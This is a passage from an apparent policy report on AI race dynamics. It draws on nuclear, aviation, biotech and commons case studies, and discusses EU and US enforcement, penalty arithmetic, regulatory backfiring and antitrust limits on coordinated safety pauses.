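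The Oil Spill Commission considered whether oil companies could copy INPO and found several obstacles. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* explains that oil has many more companies than nuclear power and a wider range of technology. Oil companies also worry about exposing trade secrets, and Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* adds that joint action by competitors raises antitrust concerns, which affect regulated utilities less. AI has as few leading companies as nuclear power, or fewer, but shares oil's other problems. A utility could lend engineers to a struggling plant in another state without losing customers to it, but OpenAI engineers who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic's training runs would learn things that could help OpenAI compete.

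Even in the nuclear industry, newcomers may find inspection less attractive than established operators do. Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several reactor startups are reluctant to join INPO, whose assessments the NRC's chair calls "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor developer to join, according to *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (Nuclear News, 2026).

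### The 737 MAX: rivalry with a regulator present

Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular jet in 2010. Boeing responded the next year with the 737 MAX, which had larger engines that changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

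Boeing had a commercial reason to make the change seem small. Airlines wanted their pilots to switch from the older 737 without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. Homeland Security Newswire says that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

The Boeing case is difficult for those who think self-interest is enough, because almost every pressure described earlier should have restrained the company. The victims were passengers of Boeing's own customers, investigators could trace the crashes to the company, and it had enough money to pay damages. The grounding cost it about $20 billion. Boeing's managers assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, so they probably did not knowingly accept a crash. The race with Airbus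 gave them a strong reason not to question that assumption.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the 737 MAX, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

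Flying on a large airline is extremely safe despite the 737 MAX crashes, and manufacturers, airlines and regulators have all contributed to that. Regulators could also ground every MAX within days, whereas nobody could withdraw an AI model whose weights are public. But leading AI companies share Boeing's main difficulty, which is that the people who best understand the product work for a company trying to catch a rival.

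### Asilomar: rivals with nothing to sell

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Some feared they might accidentally create dangerous bacteria, for example by adding genes from a virus that causes tumours. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they could assess the risks. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

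Nobody had the power to enforce the request, but scientists seem to have followed it. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned the recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded.

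The biologists were rivals too, since the first to make a discovery gets most of the credit. But delay harmed them less than it would harm a company. They had no investors to repay and no customers to lose. The pause lasted only about seven months and stopped only certain experiments, so they could continue other work. A scientist who ignored it might have been the first person infected, and would have struggled to publish the results or keep the respect of colleagues.

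Commercial interests appeared almost immediately. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and investors helped found Genentech, the first major genetic engineering company, in 1976. The 1976 rules did not bind private companies without federal funding. A voluntary pause would have been harder to arrange five years later.

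The moratorium shows that rivals can stop without a law, but it doesn't show that stopping prevented a disaster. Later research suggested that most of the feared experiments were much less dangerous than critics had thought, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years. AI companies can likewise define particular experiments to postpone, as Amodei's proposed capability checkpoints would. But the pauses of 2026 were shorter than seven months, and companies with enormous computing bills face more financial pressure to continue than professors with public grants did.

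### What made Ostrom's communities succeed?

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that shared something anyone could overuse, such as a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal. Many had managed the resource themselves, some for centuries, while others had failed. Economists had often assumed that such communities would ruin the resource unless the state took control or divided it into private property.

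In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 allowed families to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Anyone could count the cows, and the local official who fined families for sending too many kept half of each fine. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers drew lots for starting positions each September and then moved to the next spot every day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers mostly enforced this rule themselves, because anyone who arrived at a good spot and found somebody else there had reason to complain.

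Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. The table asks whether leading AI companies met them by the end of 2026.

| Ostrom's condition | Do AI companies meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | Partly: a few companies lead, but others can enter |
| Rules suit local conditions | Doubtful: nobody knows where the danger begins |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | The companies can, but the public mostly can't |
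| Monitors are users or answer to them | Partly: outside evaluators have limited access |
| Penalties start small and rise with repeated breaches | No |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | No |
| The government lets users make their own rules | Partly: antitrust law may limit agreements |
| Large systems have several layers of organisation | Barely: companies have made joint promises across borders, but no body enforces them |

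Graduated penalties help because, unlike grim trigger, they allow for honest people sometimes breaking rules by mistake. Suppose each member of a community has a 5% chance of an accidental breach each season. If the community expelled members for a first breach, it would lose 64% of its honest members within 20 seasons. If it fined them for the first two breaches and expelled them only for the third, it would lose less than 8%.

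A community can punish the first few breaches lightly only if it can survive them. If a family grazes one cow too many on a shared pasture, it does a little damage and the grass grows back. AI companies could use graduated penalties, which rise with repeated breaches, for filing safety reports late or restricting evaluators. But they could not rely on such penalties to prevent a breach that might cause an irreversible catastrophe.

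Ostrom's successful cases also depended partly on the state. Her seventh condition requires governments to accept the community's right to organise, and some of the Californian water users she studied relied on courts to settle how much each could pump.

The most important limit on the comparison is that Ostrom chose only cases in which users could seriously harm one another but could not do major harm to outsiders. In Törbel, the families who made the rules were the same ones who would suffer from overgrazing. AI companies face a similar problem when a disaster would ruin them all, and Ostrom's work gives some reason to think a small group could manage it. But the rest of the world would bear most of the harm from an unsafe deployment, and her findings give no reason to expect the companies to protect people who have no part in making their rules.

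## What does outside enforcement add, and where does it fail?

A company has little reason of its own to protect people who will never be its customers. A government can supply one by making an unsafe release expensive. Let *G* be the company's gain from the release, *F* the penalty, and *p* the chance that the authorities discover the breach and collect the penalty. The release stops paying when

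*pF* > *G*.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Union can fine providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. If the company would gain €500 million by skipping required safety work and releasing a model three months early, that fine deters it only if the chance of paying is above one-third. If the gain were €2 billion, the maximum fine would not deter the company even if it were certain.

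A fine deters less the later it arrives. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a €1.5 billion fine that arrives after two years counts as about €1.2 billion today, so the chance of paying it has to be above 41% to deter the company. The Commission, the EU's executive, may also fine a company less than the maximum, which is about 11 days' revenue for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

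The Commission can also restrict access to a model, which could cost a company much more. If Europe provided a fifth of the company's turnover, six months without European sales would cost it €5 billion in revenue.

Penalizing unsafe conduct has an advantage over awarding damages for accidents, because a regulator can collect the penalty while the company still has money. In the example at the start, a company released a dangerous model because its expected earnings exceeded its own expected loss by $1 billion. An expected fine of more than $1 billion for the release itself would have led the company to hold the model back.

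### Trusting rivals to hold back

Enforcement can also change what a company expects from its rivals. In the assurance game described earlier, a company does best to hold back if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too. Suppose it has four rivals, and holding back is the better choice only if all four do the same. If each is 80% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is 41%, so the company races. If a law raised each rival's likelihood to 95%, the chance would be 81%, and the company would hold back even if it expected no fine.

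Hobbes expected a common power to assure people that others would keep their agreements. Outside enforcement can give AI companies the same reassurance about their rivals, but only if they believe the authorities would punish a breach. Large penalties aren't enough if companies expect the authorities to ignore the law.

### What can the law compel?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives regulators the strongest powers over AI developers of any measure covered here. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers must document their models and tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do.

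Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk of widespread harm, must also test their models for weaknesses and possible misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattacks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that publishing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties. Developers get extra time to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

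The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to the developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Some of the companies that received requests were Chinese. The requests are a preliminary step and do not mean that any company broke the law. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

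Enforcement against general-purpose developers appears to have gone no further by early December. But that month the EU introduced a rule that makes the right to release a system depend on its safeguards. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban covers a general-purpose tool if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

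American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will also require audits from 2028. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in an average of more than $3 million every half hour. Fines this small would hardly affect a decision to release a major model, though a published incident report could still lead to lawsuits or lost customers.

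### How would a regulator find out?

Anyone can try an image generator to see whether it produces illegal pictures, but very few people can check whether a company's unreleased agents could escape from a test environment. OpenAI itself had misjudged how secure its training was before September 2026, and a regulator relying on its answers would have made the same mistake.

The AI Office can get information from sources other than the model providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it has set up separate tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Commission can fine companies for incorrect or misleading answers, which discourages lying but does not help when a company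 is mistaken about its own system.

Systems that companies use only internally are even harder to supervise. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says EU rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. But many of the Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market, so it is less clear how far the Act applies to a model that never leaves the developer's own computers.

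Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, could make detection more likely because they would see a company's internal systems and training processes, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In the earlier example with a €1.5 billion fine, increasing the chance of paying from 20% to 60% would raise the expected penalty from €300 million to €900 million. A company that stood to gain €500 million by breaking the rules would then be better off complying. The evaluators would also shorten the monitoring lag if they could tell rivals that a company had sped up.

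The Peach Bottom nuclear plant showed that inspectors' warnings may not be enough, so evaluators must be able to report a breach to somebody who can punish it. An evaluator who can report only to the company's board gives it information but adds no external penalty. A law could protect evaluators' access, require them to report serious dangers to a regulator, and have someone other than the company choose and pay them.

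Companies have real reasons to limit an evaluator's access, since the evaluator might leak trade secrets or visit several rivals. The law could make evaluators liable for leaks and restrict what they may copy.

### Who gains from the rules?

The fear of regulatory capture has some basis. A safety programme costing €10 million a year would take 0.02% of an annual turnover of €50 billion, but 10% of a turnover of €100 million. Large companies may therefore support expensive rules that do little for safety.

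Exempting smaller companies can prevent much of this. The main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a small company can also build a dangerous system, especially as computing becomes cheaper. Thresholds based on a model's capability would cover that company, but they require tests that can reliably identify dangerous models.

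Regulators may also become too close to the companies they supervise. They often need those companies' technical knowledge, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it let Boeing employees check much of the 737 MAX. Independent testers can reduce this dependence, but only if governments can afford to hire people AI companies also want.

### What about rivals in other countries?

Governments often resist strict rules because foreign companies might take the lead while domestic ones are slowed down. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the policy of giving up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

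Abiri disputes all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that gives up safety for speed may gain only a brief advantage. But the same rapid spread of technology also limits what one country's rules can do. If foreign developers are only months behind, they may soon build a dangerous system that a domestic law has blocked at home.

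His claim that regulation can help innovation is less convincing for catastrophic risks. He says environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Those standards increased demand for a new product, electric cars, whereas a rule that delays a dangerous model may give customers nothing new to buy. Clear rules could still help developers by specifying what safety work they need to do.

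A law can reduce risk without covering every developer. Suppose five developers each add about 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and a law halves the risk from three of them. The total falls from about 10 points to 7. The two developers outside the law would each have to add another 1.5 points to cancel that benefit. They might do so if they saw a chance to overtake the others, but they might also feel less pressure to rush if their rivals slowed down.

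Regulators of a large market can apply its laws to foreign companies that want to sell there. The EU can question Chinese companies because they sell in Europe. It has much less influence over a company that doesn't need European customers, and almost none over a foreign military project.

### Can a safety rule make AI less safe?

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak rule aimed at the wrong company could reduce safety. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and chooses how much to invest in its safety and performance. A specialist, such as a firm that makes software for hospitals, then improves the system for its own customers. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance.

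In the simplest example, the two companies split revenue equally, and one more unit of safety or performance always adds one unit of revenue. The cost of each company's contribution to safety is the square of that contribution, and performance works the same way. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 0.4 units of safety. The unregulated product already has 0.5, but the rule reduces total safety to 0.4 because the general developer can now leave all the safety work to the specialist, which must supply 0.4 units to sell the product. The general developer's share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves its own safety cost of 0.0625, so it earns more overall.

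The table shows what happens under different rules. Each company's profit includes its share of the revenue from performance.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 for the finished product | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
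| 0.7 for the finished product | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.538 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the finished product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

A stricter minimum of 0.7 raises safety, but the specialist does all the safety work and keeps almost no profit. Above 0.75, the specialist would abandon the product unless the general developer contributed more.

With suitable rules for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. Without the rules, neither would invest this much, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it. The companies can't rely on promises to invest more, because the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. The rules help both companies by preventing either from leaving the work to the other.

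Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of their model with costs of this general kind, some weak rule will backfire, provided that both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. Letting the companies renegotiate their shares of the revenue does not always prevent this. But a rule backfires only if the minimum it sets is no higher than the safety level the companies would reach anyway, and never if it covers only the general developer.

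The model assumes that the regulator can measure safety and punish every breach, and that customers pay for all improvements in safety. It leaves out competing developers and harm to outsiders. These simplifications are least realistic for catastrophic risks, so the model is a better guide to where rules should apply than to how strict they should be. Its implications for where rules should apply support the order in which the EU's rules are taking effect. Duties for developers of general-purpose AI already apply, while The National Law Review reports that most duties for high-risk uses, such as medical devices and hiring, will not start until December 2027 or August 2028.

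### Voluntary promises with compulsory penalties

Penalties can also cause harm if they stop companies from taking risks that are worth taking. A regulator might avoid this by making safety commitments voluntary and punishing only the companies that break theirs. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests this idea in the short race described earlier, where unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work.

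Before each race, two developers can sign an agreement to work safely, which takes effect only if both sign. When risk is moderate, the most successful strategy is to offer to sign, work safely if the rival signs, and punish the rival if it breaks the agreement. If the rival refuses to sign, a developer using this strategy also works unsafely, so the rival gains no lead by refusing.

Ignoring the small costs of signing and of working safely, developers therefore gain by signing a commitment once the chance of disaster exceeds 33%. Above that same threshold, they earn more if all of them work safely. Without commitments or punishment, safe work spreads only when that chance exceeds 78%.

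The agreement still has to deter cheats. In one version, a developer that punishes a cheat cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and its own from 1 to 0.7, so it can then overtake the cheat. In a less efficient version, punishment reduces both speeds by 1. The cheat still moves at 0.5 while the punisher stops, and some cheats survive. An outside institution can punish cheats without slowing any careful developer, and Han and colleagues find that this works about as well as effective punishment by rivals.

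They also find that punishing all unsafe work, whether or not a developer has made a promise, suppresses risk-taking in races where developers would earn more by taking risks. They call this over-regulation. But they again count only the developers' earnings, so they consider unsafe work desirable even in a race with a 30% chance of disaster. If a disaster would also harm the public, a government has good reason to punish unsafe developers that never promised anything.

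Getting every company to sign would also be difficult. If five companies were each 90% likely to accept, independently of the others, the chance that all five would accept is only 59%. A government could offer incentives, such as public contracts, but companies that expected to win the race might still refuse.

If insurance were compulsory, a company could not operate until an insurer agreed to cover it. Trout recommends a mandate limited to catastrophic risks. He would forbid companies from meeting it through a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures, because no outsider would then inspect the company. He also thinks insurance would work best if the law made developers pay for covered accidents even when they had not been careless, because victims would not have to prove negligence.

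An insurance mandate has the same basic weakness as a fine that is too small. If the law required only €1 billion of cover for an accident that could cause €100 billion of damage, the insurer would have no financial reason to care about the other €99 billion. Requiring full cover might stop companies from operating, because insurers could not safely promise to pay for the worst disasters. The government could set a high limit and use direct rules to address the risk of accidents that would exceed it.

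### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Companies could sign a private contract with financial penalties instead of waiting for a new law. But the contract might be illegal under competition law, in which case a court would normally refuse to enforce it. The companies could then lose the penalties that made the agreement credible, and could also be liable for damages.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act is the main American law against agreements that restrict competition. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal "per se", meaning without weighing their benefits. These usually include agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output.

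Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that an agreement to pause development could count as a limit on output. He considers four pause schemes that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, a company whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops working on similar models until it has dealt with the danger, and other companies stop too.

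| Arrangement | Why companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They have signed a contract with one another | Considerable, since a court could find it automatically illegal |
| Shared auditor | Each has promised the same auditor to stop if any company's model fails | Uncertain, but independent and objective tests would help |
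| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders them to | None, if they only do what the law requires |

Of the arrangements that bind the companies, a government order therefore carries the least legal risk. A truly voluntary pause is legal, but each company still has to trust its rivals.

Felstead agrees with American antitrust officials that existing law leaves room for safety cooperation, and thinks most joint testing and incident reporting would probably be legal. Mondaq reports that officials have pointed to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity as a possible template. That statement covers technical information about threats, but it does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

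Government guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits, in which a successful plaintiff can usually collect three times the actual damages. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a blog post written by ChatGPT, describes a suit filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development. According to the post, proof of harm to consumers is the weakest part of the case. Even a weak case may discourage companies from signing an agreement, because defending against it costs money and could expose internal documents.

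Lawmakers could reduce this risk by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects some joint research. Under the act, courts apply the rule of reason and can limit a successful plaintiff to actual damages, so companies that caused $1 billion of harm could owe $1 billion instead of $3 billion. Its protections currently exclude many restrictions on output. Felstead suggests an exception for time-limited safety pauses that respond to a specific danger and follow a transparent, reviewable process.

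He also considers an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on a 2015 cybersecurity law. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 to exempt sharing of threat information. Such an exemption would help companies warn one another but would not necessarily let them agree to pause. Companies could also ask the Department of Justice to review a plan before they carry it out, though its answer would not bind private plaintiffs.

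AI companies have asked for much more. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies worry that even a narrower waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Companies legally allowed to discuss a slowdown could also use the meetings to protect their profits, for example by delaying a safe, cheaper model.

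A government could require an official to attend those meetings, publish the terms of any agreement, and set a date for it to expire. These limits would make collusion harder, but the exemption would still only permit companies to slow down. To make them keep the agreement, the government would also have to let a court or regulator enforce the penalties.
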